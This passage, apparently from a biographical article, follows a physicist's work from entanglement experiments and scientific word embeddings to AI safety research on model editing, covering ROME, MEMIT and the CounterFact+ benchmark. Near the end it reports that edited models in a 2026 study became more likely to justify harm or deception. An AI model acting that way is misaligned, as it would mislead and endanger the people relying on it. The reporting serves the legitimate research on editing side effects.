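# Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier: from quantum physics to AI safety research at Apart Research

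## Background and training in quantum physics

Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier is a physicist by training who works in AI safety, research meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. After a doctorate in experimental quantum physics at the University of Vienna, Hoelscher-Obermaier worked in AI engineering at startups and then directed research at Apart Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization founded in 2022 that runs hackathons and fellowships and publishes research. By October 2026, Apart's website listed Hoelscher-Obermaier as a research advisor.

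Hoelscher-Obermaier's own profile on the website Mentoring Club dates from a time as co-director of Apart. It describes the two parts of the organization's work, research hackathons called Sprints and a mostly remote research fellowship called Apart Lab. The profile mentions an education in "philosophy and physics", but it doesn't include a degree, university or date for the philosophy, or reasons for the later changes of field. The physics is much better documented, beginning with a theoretical paper on quantum communication.

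### Relaying entanglement through a fibre

Entanglement is a correlation between quantum systems stronger than any that classical physics allows. Quantum communication schemes need to share it between distant places. Optical fibre can carry entangled light, but it absorbs some of that light, so the entanglement weakens with distance. One possible remedy is a station halfway along that joins two short links into a long one. Working at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, Hoelscher-Obermaier and van Loock (2010) examined in *Optimal Gaussian Entanglement Swapping* whether such a station works better than sending the light directly.

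The joining operation is entanglement swapping. It starts with two entangled pairs of light beams, beams 1 and 2 and beams 3 and 4. Beam 1 stays at the near end of the line, beam 4 goes to the far end, and beams 2 and 3 meet at the station. There a half-silvered mirror mixes them, and detectors measure one property of each mixed beam. This measurement destroys beams 2 and 3 but leaves beams 1 and 4 entangled, although beams 1 and 4 have never met. It also leaves them displaced by a random amount that depends on the measurement result. The station sends the result to both ends, and each end shifts its beam to undo the displacement.

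How large should the shift be? A beam of light has two fluctuating properties, q and p, which behave like the position and momentum of a pendulum. For the states in the paper, three numbers describe a pair. The variances a and b measure how much each beam fluctuates, and the covariance c measures how closely the two beams follow each other: their q values move together and their p values move oppositely. Each end multiplies the station's result by a gain g before shifting its beam. Hoelscher-Obermaier and van Loock found the best choice to be

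g = c/(a + b), the same at both ends.

With this gain, the random displacements cancel for every measurement result. The variance a becomes a − c²/(a + b), b falls by the same amount, and the covariance becomes c²/(a + b). Any other gain leaves some random displacement, which adds noise to the pair when averaged over many runs. Earlier papers had shifted only one of the two beams, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and van Loock showed that this is not enough in general.

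With a = b = 1 and c = 0.866, in units where a beam containing no light has variance 1/2, the gain is 0.433. After the swap, the variance is 0.625 and the covariance is 0.375. Purity is 1 for a quantum state with no ordinary statistical uncertainty and lower for a degraded one. It is 1 both before and after the swap, but the correlation weakens. The average of the variances of q₁ − q₄ and p₁ + p₄ measures this correlation, and lower values mean it is stronger. The average is 0.27 for the original pairs, 0.5 for the swapped pair, and 1 for two unrelated beams containing no light.

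The preserved purity was a surprise because swapping reduces purity in the better-known case of qubits, quantum systems with two states. Swapping two qubit pairs that each match the ideal state with a fidelity of 0.9 gives, for one common kind of imperfection, a pair with a fidelity of only 0.82. Swapped light beams keep the purity of the original pairs, even when those pairs are impure. Two half-length links lose less light than one full-length link, so a line with a station delivers a purer pair than a line without one.

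This seemed to favor stations, and the first calculations supported that. The comparison depends mainly on squeezing, which strengthens the correlations between the source's two beams but also makes them more vulnerable to loss. When Hoelscher-Obermaier and van Loock compared the two schemes at the same high squeezing, swapping at the station often delivered more entanglement, contradicting an earlier published claim that swapping always does worse.

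The second half of the paper shows that this advantage disappears when the swap is compared with direct transmission. Any entangled pair that comes out of the swap is identical to one that could have been made with a different amount of squeezing and sent directly through some fibre. Suppose each half of the line passes 50% of the light, so that the whole line passes 25%, and only one beam of each pair has to travel. For the pairs in the example above, the paper's formulas show that the swapped pair matches one sent through a fibre that passes just 12.5%. With much stronger squeezing (a = b = 5 at the source), the equivalent fibre passes 22.5%, still less than 25%. In that second case, the swapped pair also matches one from a weaker source, with a = 3.4 instead of 5.

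This weaker effective source explains the apparent benefit. Too much squeezing harms the direct link, and the swap reduces the effective squeezing. Reducing the squeezing at the source works at least as well and needs no station. Hoelscher-Obermaier and van Loock concluded that direct transmission with properly chosen squeezing always does at least as well as swapping. They proved this for a station in the middle of the line and gave only an informal argument for other positions. The result means that a quantum repeater, a chain of stations for long distances, has to start with distillation, which concentrates the entanglement of several weak pairs into fewer strong ones.

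### The doctorate in Vienna

For the doctorate, Hoelscher-Obermaier joined Markus Aspelmeyer's group at the University of Vienna, which works on optomechanics, the study of how light and small moving objects act on each other. Light exerts a slight pressure. When it bounces back and forth many times between two good mirrors, the pressure adds up until it can noticeably move a tiny mirror or membrane. In 2007, Vitali, Gigan, Aspelmeyer and colleagues had calculated in *Optomechanical entanglement between a movable mirror and a cavity field* that this pressure could entangle the light with a vibrating mirror, even at temperatures above 20 K. Such a mirror contains an enormous number of atoms, so the experiment would extend quantum physics to a new scale of mass. Hoelscher-Obermaier gave this as the motivation in a short abstract for the Vienna doctoral programme CoQuS.

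Hoelscher-Obermaier's thesis, *Generation and Detection of Quantum Entanglement in Optomechanical Systems* (2017), has two parts. The first reports a completed experiment that used noisy measurements of light to estimate a small vibrating object's motion at each instant. The object was a cantilever, a tiny springboard, carrying a mirror. It vibrated about 1.28 million times a second while two laser beams probed it. The group analysed the signals with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers widely use for tracking. The filter predicts the next measurement from a mathematical model of the system, then uses the difference between the predicted and actual measurements to correct its estimate. The size of the correction depends on how reliable the prediction and the measurement are.

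This kind of filter depends on an accurate model, and the thesis includes a test of the model. If the model is right, the prediction errors should be pure noise, with about 95% of them within two standard deviations of zero. The measured shares were close to 95%. In the better of two settings, the filter reduced uncertainty about the object's motion as much as cooling the object by a factor of 27 would have. Hoelscher-Obermaier describes this as the first experimental demonstration of optimal state estimation in cavity optomechanics, and the group published it in 2015. The filter ran on recorded data. Running it live to steer the object looked feasible with existing electronics, but this apparatus was too noisy for quantum-level control.

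The second part concerns entanglement itself, which is hard to detect because no instrument can directly read out the quantum state of a vibrating membrane. The only sufficiently precise probe is more light. The solution uses two processes that occur whenever laser light meets a vibrating object. In one, the light loses a little energy, creating a quantum of vibration and a photon of slightly lower frequency. This process can entangle the light with the motion. In the other, a quantum of vibration disappears and a photon of slightly higher frequency comes out, which transfers the state of the motion to the light. If earlier lower-frequency light is entangled with later higher-frequency light, the vibration must have carried the entanglement from one to the other.

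Physicists had already done this in 2013 with two separate microwave pulses and an electrical circuit. The Vienna scheme instead shines a laser on the membrane continuously. Detectors record all the light that comes back, and a computer later extracts an "early" and a "late" piece of light from the recording and calculates how they correlate. Klemens Hammerer of the University of Hannover and Sebastian Hofer of the University of Vienna first proposed the scheme. Hoelscher-Obermaier extended it to objects that vibrate in many ways at once, as a real membrane does. Neighbouring vibrations leave overlapping traces in the light, which can hide the entanglement completely. The extension analyses early and late pieces for all the important vibrations together. In simulations with realistic laser noise, this recovered the entanglement.

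The analysis ran into problems with real data. The group cooled a silicon nitride membrane to about 5 K, and Hoelscher-Obermaier analysed 47 of its vibrations at once. The analysis has one adjustable setting, the width of the frequency band around each vibration. The results were at least physically possible for bands narrower than 30 kHz, but wider bands gave results that violated quantum mechanics. Above roughly 120 kHz, the calculated entanglement rose sharply to implausible values.

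To find the fault, Hoelscher-Obermaier ran the same analysis on a recording of plain laser noise, which contains no signal from the membrane and should show no correlations beyond chance. The recording showed strong correlations, which grew with the width of the band. The detection electronics did not respond equally to all frequencies, so they mixed the signals from the early and late pieces of light and created false correlations. The main cause was a filter that the experiment could not simply do without, because it kept a control signal from overloading the digitizer. In the thesis, he lists possible repairs, including faster detectors, a colder refrigerator and a mathematical correction for the electronics. He presents a detection method that works in simulation, and does not claim to have observed the entanglement.

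### What became of the question

The group continued this work with Moghadas Nia's (2018) thesis, *Multimode optomechanics in the strong cooperativity regime*, which covers a membrane with many modes of vibration. A year later, in *Stationary optomechanical entanglement between a mechanical oscillator and its measurement apparatus*, Gut, Winkler and colleagues (2019) justified the indirect method. Hoelscher-Obermaier was third of the twelve authors. They proved that entanglement between early and late light implies entanglement between light and object, provided that the two pieces of light meet the object one after the other and that nothing links the three beforehand. If the two pieces of light are not entangled, the object may still be entangled with the light, or it may not.

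Gut and colleagues also calculated that, under ideal conditions, the noise in a suitable combination of the two pieces of light drops to half the level of ordinary laser noise. A very small amount of entanglement remains even when heat disturbs the object faster than the light can read it out. In *Stationary optomechanical entanglement*, a notice about the published version, the University of Vienna group warned that a real experiment would contain noise missing from the model and should therefore aim for a strong signal. This was sensible advice after the 2017 membrane data. Gut and colleagues still described the experimental proof as an open task.

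In a 2024 thesis on detecting this kind of entanglement, Corentin Gut thanked Hoelscher-Obermaier, among others, for contributing directly to the material. In a collaboration between the California Institute of Technology and Vienna, Direkci, Winkler and colleagues (2025) proved an unexpected result in *Characterizing stationary optomechanical entanglement in the presence of non-Markovian noise*. When the incoming light carries no noise beyond the quantum minimum, the entanglement between the object and the outgoing light does not depend on how strongly the two interact. Much of the group's laboratory work had meanwhile turned to levitation. The University of Vienna's *Theses* page lists several doctorates since 2018 on particles that float in a vacuum.

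*Stationary entanglement of a levitated oscillator with an optical field* (Deplano, Pontin and colleagues, 2026) eventually settled the matter with an experiment in Florence. The team held a glass sphere 100 nanometres across in a focused laser beam between two mirrors, at room temperature. They used one laser field to cool the sphere's motion and reveal its position, and a second at the same time to create the entanglement. Their measure of separability must be below 1 for entanglement to be present, and they obtained 0.918, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.029 and a further systematic uncertainty of 0.02. The margin is modest, but the effect persisted as they varied the laser frequencies over a range of more than 40 kHz. A levitated sphere also avoids much of the difficulty with the Vienna data, because its centre can move in only three directions, while the membrane analysis had to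 include 47 vibrations.

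## Startup work on software that reads scientific papers

After the doctorate, Hoelscher-Obermaier spent more than five years in startups as an AI research engineer and software developer. Hoelscher-Obermaier's Mentoring Club profile lists the most recent subjects as extracting data from scientific publications, knowledge graphs, word embeddings, text summarization, and benchmarking language software. Benchmarking came up again in the later work on AI safety. The profile names no employer, but three papers from 2021 to 2023 give Hoelscher-Obermaier's affiliation as Iris.ai, a Norwegian company. Public sources don't give the dates of that job or name any other startup.

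According to the company's own history, *How Iris.ai began*, the founders met in the summer of 2015 on a course where they had to come up with a business that would help a billion people. Whatever problem they discussed, they didn't know what scientists had already found and had no easy way to look it up, so they decided to work on that. In 2021 the company won a grant from the Research Council of Norway for a chemistry project called the AI Chemist. *Iris.ai and CORE cooperate to build AI Chemist* (Notay, 2022) described the goal as software that reads the chemical literature, picks out compounds, properties and processes, and connects them in one large network. Chemistry had more than 11 million publications by then. All three papers came out of this project.

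### Why scientific words cause trouble

Software of this period usually represented words as embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, arranged so that words with similar meanings lie close together. In a common method called skip-gram, a program goes through a large body of text, predicts the words around each word from that word's vector, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. "Aspirin" and "ibuprofen" occur in similar sentences, so they end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

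The quality of the vectors depends on the training text. A word that occurs only three times gets very few corrections to its vector, and a word that entered the language after training has no vector. Some common words also have a second, technical meaning, such as "base" in chemistry. These are often the words that matter most in science. A paper about a new compound, for example, will use the compound's name repeatedly.

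### Retraining on chemistry

One remedy is to take an embedding trained on general text and continue training it on text from the field. This works for many embeddings, but it failed for a newer kind called JoSE, which other researchers had introduced in 2019. Gongolidis, Minton and colleagues (2021) found the cause of the failure and largely fixed it in *Domain-adaptation of spherical embeddings*, a poster abstract for the SciNLP 2021 meeting.

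JoSE learns vectors for words and whole documents together and gives them all the same length, so they lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. The Iris.ai team noticed that the vectors kept moving by about the same amount in every pass through the text, because the whole sphere was rotating. This does little harm while all the vectors rotate together, since the angles between them stay the same. But continued training moves only some of the vectors, so the rest become misaligned with them. The resulting error is much larger than the small shifts in meaning that the new text should produce.

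Part of the cause was a likely mistake in JoSE's published code. One scaling factor didn't match the formula in the JoSE paper, and the team could find no justification for the values in the code. Removing the factor halved the movement. To correct the rest, they calculated the rotation that would best align the vectors with an earlier copy and applied it after training.

JoSE also had no way to continue training the document vectors. The team tried two solutions, compression and construction. Compression represents each old document by the few keywords whose vectors are closest to its own, and uses them to adjust the document's vector when the word vectors change. Construction replaces the document's vector with the average of its words' vectors, which is simpler and faster because there is no separate document vector to store and update.

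They tested both by sorting documents into topics. The program guessed each document's topic from the topics of the documents with the nearest vectors. The team assembled two of the five document collections from research abstracts. The one closest to the company's real problem had about 210,000 abstracts, with 14 general topics for the first round of training and three chemistry topics for the second. On this collection, JoSE scored 0.78 out of 1 when it learned from all the text at once. Plain continued training lowered the score to 0.59, compared with 0.73 using compression and 0.76 using construction. Word2Vec, an older and simpler embedding, scored 0.71 after the same two rounds.

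Across all five collections, construction cut the average performance loss from adaptation from 12% to 2%, compared with about 0.7% for Word2Vec. That made JoSE usable for this purpose, but not clearly better than the older Word2Vec, which was still ahead on three of the five collections and level on a fourth after the second round. Construction also gives up much of what made JoSE distinctive, since the team built Word2Vec's document vectors the same way, by averaging word vectors. Hoelscher-Obermaier was fifth of the six authors, all at Iris.ai, and the abstract doesn't list their individual contributions.

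### Placing a new word with a knowledge graph

Continued training still needs text that uses the new word. In *Leveraging knowledge graphs to update scientific word embeddings using latent semantic imputation*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Stevinson and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to do without such text. They took the missing information from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things and whose links are relationships between them. Many scientific fields maintain and update such graphs, so a new term can appear in one while it is still rare in published text. They used Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a large graph of medical terms.

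The method itself, latent semantic imputation, came from Yao, Yu and Xiao (2019), in *Enhancing Domain Word Embedding via Latent Semantic Imputation*. It assumes that a word's neighbours in specialist data are also roughly its neighbours in ordinary text. The original version needed a table of numbers as its specialist data. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues extended it to graphs, in four steps:

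1. Turn the graph into vectors. The team cut MeSH from 2.3 million nodes to 58,695 and ignored the type and direction of the links. A program called node2vec then took random walks along the links and gave similar vectors to nodes that turned up on the same walks.
2. Find the anchors, the terms that have both a graph vector and a word vector. There were 12,676 of them.
3. For each missing word, find its nearest neighbours among the graph vectors, at least 50 of them. Then calculate how to mix the neighbours' graph vectors so that the result comes as close as possible to the missing word's own graph vector. The weights in the mixture can't be negative.
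4. Mix the neighbours' word vectors with the same weights. The result is the new word's vector.

An invented example with two neighbours and two numbers per vector shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a new blood thinner, "zeltaban", is in the graph but not in the word embedding. Its graph vector is (2, 4), and its neighbours are warfarin at (1, 5) and heparin at (5, 1). Three quarters of warfarin plus one quarter of heparin gives exactly (2, 4), so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. In the word embedding, warfarin is at (0.8, 0.2) and heparin at (0.4, 0.6). The same mixture gives zeltaban the word vector

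0.75 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.25 × (0.4, 0.6) = (0.7, 0.3).

Some of a missing word's neighbours are missing too, so the program repeats the fourth step for all the missing words, using the latest vectors each time, until the vectors hardly change. The anchors stay fixed, so a company can add words to a working product without changing the vectors it already uses or training the embedding again.

To test the method, the team used a list of pairs of medical terms that healthcare professionals had scored from 0 to 1600, once for similarity and once for relatedness. Tuberculosis and hemoptysis (coughing up blood), for example, got about 790 for similarity and 1339 for relatedness, since one is a disease and the other a symptom of it. The team then made about half of the words on the list artificially "new" by removing every sentence that contained any of them from a collection of medical research papers.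 This removed 2.36 million of the 74.4 million sentences. They trained a skip-gram embedding on the rest and used the graph to fill in the missing words.

A good embedding should put two words close together when the professionals scored the pair highly. The paper plots the correlation between the embedding's scores and the professionals' without listing exact values, but the ranking is clear. When both words in a pair were missing, imputation did significantly better than fastText, a standard method that guesses a word's vector from its spelling. When only one was missing, it did modestly better. Spelling helps with a word like "neoglycoproteins", whose parts have their own meanings, but is little use for a disease named after its discoverer.

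The team also tested whether the graph vectors were enough on their own. They rotated these vectors to align with the word vectors and used them directly for the missing words. Imputation beat this method, and in most categories it also beat the graph vectors by themselves, so the text and the graph each contributed something. In Yao, Yu and Xiao's original test, the specialist data had performed almost perfectly on its own, which left open whether imputation was worth doing.

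An embedding trained on all 74.4 million sentences, including those with the "new" words, still outperformed imputation. The test was also small, with about 125 pairs in which both words were missing. These words were not really new, but common medical terms whose sentences had been removed from the training text. A truly new word may have fewer links in the graph, and according to the paper, the quality of its vector is hard to check because so little is known about the word.

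Hoelscher-Obermaier's part is clearest in this paper. Of its seven authors, Hoelscher-Obermaier and Edward Stevinson shared first authorship, and Hoelscher-Obermaier was the listed contact. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on extracting information from scientific publications in November 2022.

### Checking chemical facts

Imputation needs an up-to-date graph, which takes a lot of human work to maintain. For example, experts classify molecules by hand in ChEBI, a database of chemicals that matter in biology. Its entry for caffeine classifies the molecule as a purine alkaloid and a food additive. ChEBI contained 147,461 entities in February 2022. Two years later, experts had fully curated 61,189 entries, according to *Chebifier*, a paper on automating part of the work.

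Hoelscher-Obermaier and Ronin Wu of Iris.ai worked with a team mostly from University College London on *Benchmarking and Analyzing In-context Learning, Fine-tuning and Supervised Learning for Biomedical Knowledge Curation* (Groves, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared three ways for a computer to decide whether a statement such as "this steroid has the role of androgen" was true. The first was to prompt GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, with six examples and a question. The second was to fine-tune, or further train, PubmedBERT, a smaller language model built from medical abstracts. The third was supervised learning, in which a simple classifier learned from the word embeddings of hundreds of thousands of true and false statements.

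Some false statements combined chemicals at random, some reversed a true statement ("androgen has the role of this steroid"), and some replaced the last term with a close relative, such as estrogen for androgen. In tests of 100 statements for each kind, half of them true, supervised learning was more accurate than GPT-4 by 11, 22 and 17 percentage points, respectively. When supervised learning had only about 6,000 training examples or fewer, most of them false, GPT-4 did better on the random and close-relative statements but remained less accurate on the reversed ones.

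Surprisingly, random vectors at first worked better than any real embedding, scoring 0.956 against 0.935 for the best of the others. Groves and colleagues suspected that the cause was the names of the chemicals, which are full of fragments like "1", "2" and "6r". A real embedding gives these fragments similar vectors, so different chemicals start to look alike, while random vectors keep them apart. Ignoring fragments shorter than three characters made more difference than the choice of embedding. It raised the score of an embedding trained on only 7,201 chemistry papers from 0.916 to 0.969, above the 0.957 that random vectors reached with the same change.

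Hoelscher-Obermaier probably contributed little to this paper. The statement of contributions credits other people with the idea, the models, the analysis and the draft. The only contribution it lists for Hoelscher-Obermaier is one it lists for all the authors, reviewing and approving the manuscript.

All three papers predate the current approach. In 2025 and 2026, developers usually give this kind of work to a large language model that searches a collection of documents and then reads the relevant passages, so it can read a new term's definition along with the term. Embeddings are now used mainly in the search step, where they represent whole passages instead of single words. Iris.ai has also moved in this direction. Its job advert *Senior NLP Research Engineer* (2025) describes products for retrieving documents and evaluating language models.

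## A hackathon project on editing facts in language models

Hoelscher-Obermaier's earliest known work in AI safety comes from a 48-hour hackathon that Apart Research ran from 11 to 13 November 2022. Its topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Teams of up to six people worked online or at one of five sites, including Tallinn and Atlanta, and each submitted a short report. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* lists 25 entries and names Esben Kran and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda as hosts alongside Apart. One entry, "Model editing hazards at the example of ROME", came from a team of three that included Hoelscher-Obermaier and Jochem Hölscher.

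The project was one of four winners. Participants rated the entries, and Kran and Nanda then chose the winners. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* does not rank the four.

The entry was about model editing, which means changing a trained language model's internal numbers, without retraining it, so that it outputs a different fact. Developers want this because models pick up false and outdated facts during training. A good edit also has high specificity, meaning that it leaves the model's other outputs unchanged. The team used ROME, then a new editing method, to change the Louvre's location in a model's outputs from Paris to Rome.

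The team first tested whether the model drew the obvious conclusions from an edit and found, as they had expected, that it did not. After an edit that put the Louvre in Rome, the model did not place the museum in Italy. After an edit that made Trump Michelle Obama's spouse, it did not name her as his. Another critique from the AI safety community, *But is it really in Rome*, pointed out that ROME's edits work in only one direction.

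The second, more important finding was that once the text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model gave "Rome" in answers that had nothing to do with museums. For example, it completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The team named this problem "loud facts". Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact seemed to cause it too, but less often. The ROME paper had reported good specificity, so the team concluded that the measurement was at fault and proposed a harder one, Specificity+. Nanda called the entry a clever minimal example of a hole in the ROME paper's metrics, added that those metrics were still better than the ones in other papers, and encouraged the team to write it up.

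### How ROME changes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) after searching for where a language model stores a fact, and described it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and updates the vectors through many layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

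To find the fact, they ran the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In a normal run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".
2. In a damaged run, random noise blurs the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In a repair run, the noise stays, but the researchers restore one internal vector to its value from the normal run. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that vector carries some of the fact.

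Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the output of a feed-forward part recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention part.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated a feed-forward part in the middle of the model as a lookup table. Its input, the key, is a vector that identifies the subject, and its output, the value, is a vector that holds facts about the subject. The table is a matrix W, so looking up the key k means calculating Wk. To change where the model places the Louvre, ROME averages the key over a few dozen short texts ending in "Louvre", then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Rome". It then edits W so that the Louvre's key gives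 v and the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

Some disturbance is unavoidable. In the simplest case, where the keys in use point evenly in all directions, the output for any other key x moves by

(v − Wk) × (k · x)/(k · k).

Suppose the Louvre's key is (1, 0), its old value is (1, 0) and its new value is (0, 1). The correction is then (−1, 1). A museum whose key is (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the Louvre's key, gets 60% of the correction, (−0.6, 0.6). A museum whose key is (0, 1), at right angles to the Louvre's, gets none. The real method also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to reduce the effect on keys that occur often.

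ROME's other safeguard is to keep the model's predictions after "The Louvre is a" close to the original ones while it searches for v, so that the model still describes the Louvre as a museum. Neither safeguard covers a text that mentions the Louvre and then changes the subject. The model reads from left to right, so the edited layer outputs its new value at the word "Louvre" regardless of what follows, and attention can carry that value to later words. This is a likely cause of loud facts, although the hackathon team didn't test it.

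The same group, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, soon extended the method in *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their new method, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once.

### A harder test

Hoelscher-Obermaier and four co-authors expanded the weekend's experiments into a full study, *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023). Julia Persson of Apart and Fazl Barez, who worked at Apart, the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics and the University of Oxford, contributed equally with Hoelscher-Obermaier. The other co-authors were Kran, who had judged the hackathon, and Ioannis Konstas of the Edinburgh centre. It was Hoelscher-Obermaier's first paper with any of the four, and it drew on experience benchmarking language models during the startup years.

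They set out to improve CounterFact, a benchmark from the ROME paper. It contains 21,919 false statements, which a researcher edits into a model one at a time. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. CounterFact tests the edited model on other French speakers, with prompts such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". If the edit affected only the fact about Darrieux, the model should still favor "French".

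This test has two weaknesses. Its prompts about Montesquieu or Léon Blum never mention Darrieux, so they rarely trigger a loud fact. It also compares only two words, the true answer and the edited one. After the Louvre edit, mentioning the museum also made the model more likely to produce related words such as "Vatican", an effect CounterFact does not measure.

To address the first problem, Hoelscher-Obermaier and his co-authors built CounterFact+, a benchmark that puts the edited statement in front of every test prompt. For example, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" comes just before the question about Montesquieu. They call the benchmark dynamic because the prompts change with the edit.

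CounterFact's main measure is the Neighborhood Score, the share of test prompts for which the edited model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. A score of 1 is perfect. A companion measure, the Neighborhood Magnitude, is the difference between the two probabilities. To cover the rest of the vocabulary, the paper adds a third measure, the Neighborhood KL Divergence:

NKL = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/P′(w)).

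Here P(w) is the probability of the next token w before the edit, P′(w) is its probability after the edit, and the sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. The result is 0 if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

An invented example shows what it adds. Before an edit, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.1, "Vatican" 0.1 and everything else 0.3, which for simplicity counts as one token. After the edit, "Vatican" has 0.3 and everything else 0.1, while "Paris" and "Rome" stay the same. The two older measures register no change at all. The KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is

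0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) = 0.22.

### What the test found

The team tested ROME, MEMIT and a simple baseline called FT-L. This baseline fine-tunes a single layer on the new fact and limits how far any one number in it can move. The largest model was GPT-J, with 6 billion adjustable numbers. Its Neighborhood Scores were:

| Method on GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop | Drop beyond the unedited model's |
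|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | – |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

All three methods look almost harmless on the old test. Even the unedited model does worse on the new test, probably because language models tend to repeat recent words in their input, and the added sentence contains the false answer. The last column subtracts this effect, but only roughly, since the two effects may not simply add up. After the subtraction, ROME and MEMIT still lose four to five times as much as FT-L.

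The smaller models did worse. On GPT-2 XL, ROME fell from 0.76 on the old test to 0.14 on the new one, which means the edited model preferred the false answer on 86% of the prompts, compared with 48% for the unedited model. MEMIT fell from 0.77 to 0.32 and FT-L from 0.71 to 0.38. On GPT-2 medium, the smallest model, ROME scored far higher than FT-L on the old test (0.72 against 0.52) but lower on the new one (0.11 against 0.21).

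Larger models score higher on CounterFact+ after editing, but their higher scores before editing account for part of the improvement. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues left open whether the side effects would disappear in much larger models.

The other two measures give mostly the same result. On GPT-J, the average gap between the probabilities of the true and false answers fell from 0.05 to −0.12 with ROME and from 0.07 to −0.02 with MEMIT, so the false answer became more probable on average. With FT-L, the gap rose slightly, from 0.07 to 0.09. The KL divergence grew by a factor of about 1.6 with FT-L, 5 with ROME and 11 with MEMIT, but MEMIT's divergence started very low and was still only about half of ROME's at the end.

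On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT had a slightly lower KL divergence than FT-L even on the new test, at 9.0 against 9.5 millionths. FT-L also handles paraphrases worse, so a user who rewords the question is more likely to get the old answer. Specificity alone is a poor guide to the best method, because an edit that barely works will naturally have few side effects. The paper criticizes the old benchmark, which had ranked ROME or MEMIT at least level with FT-L for specificity on every model. With the new prompts, FT-L had the best Neighborhood Score on all three models.

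The CounterFact+ result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's added sentence contains both the subject of the edit and the false answer, while the hackathon example, "Louvre is cool", mentions only the subject. A low score could therefore come from the mention of Darrieux, which is the loud-facts explanation, or from an edited model's stronger tendency to repeat "English". Comparison with the unedited model accounts for ordinary repetition but can't separate these two causes, though either would be an unwanted side effect of the edit.

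The paper lists several other limitations. The team found the failures by inspecting test cases by hand, which is slow and could miss other kinds. They did not test dialogue or longer conversations. They also made only one edit at a time, although MEMIT's main advantage is that it can make thousands at once.

### Side effects in later research

Some single edits with ROME broke a model completely. In 2024, *Rebuilding ROME*, by Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, traced this to irregularities in ROME's implementation. With their corrected version, models no longer collapsed during long series of edits, but researchers kept finding subtler failures. *COMPKE*, a 2025 benchmark for complex questions about edited facts, cited seven studies in which edits had affected unrelated facts or reasoning.

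The closest match to loud facts came in May 2026, when *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* compared a model's full written answers before and after ROME edits. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional test, which measures only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", showed almost no change, but the written answers changed a great deal. The edited model often ignored the prompt and wrote about the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception, so an edit to a fact might affect a model's values. CounterFact+ would have missed most of this, because it tests only the next token.

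Repeated edits cause further problems. *KLOD* (2026) reviews work in which models forgot earlier edits as new ones accumulated, or became worse at reasoning and answering questions. It proposes that small changes in the probabilities of unrelated words build up from edit to edit, and tries to prevent these changes during fine-tuning. If that is right, a measure of changes across the whole probability distribution is a good early warning. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies such a measure, with the same formula as the 2023 paper's, to randomly chosen texts, and also tests the effects of 100 successive edits.

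A more basic objection applies to both CounterFact+ and the benchmark it improved. Researchers usually decide in advance which facts to check after an edit, such as the native languages of other French speakers. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that such a list can't show which other facts an update has damaged. The 2023 team changed the context of the questions but kept CounterFact's list of facts. The team anticipated part of this problem when it noted the limits of manual inspection, and the automated comparison of May 2026 is one way to address it.

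### The PIBBSS fellowship

In the summer of 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier took part in a three-month research fellowship run by PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). PIBBSS looks for parallels between intelligent behavior in nature and in machines that could help make AI safe. Its fellows usually have or are finishing a doctorate in another field, and the program pairs most of them with a mentor from AI safety. *Retrospective*, by Nora and Dusan, who ran the 2023 program, reports that it had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The fellows worked remotely for the first half and together in an office in Prague for the second.

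Hoelscher-Obermaier worked on several connected projects about the risks of systems in which many language models interact, and about whether testing the models could reveal those risks. One project tested whether a language model can recognize text it wrote. Another was a critique of MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark meant to measure ethical behavior in language models. He also worked on a classification of "scaffolded" systems, in which additional software lets a language model perform tasks such as using tools or carrying out a plan. Another project examined the case for testing language models at all, including how such tests are supposed to make AI safer.

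## Directing research at Apart, then advising it

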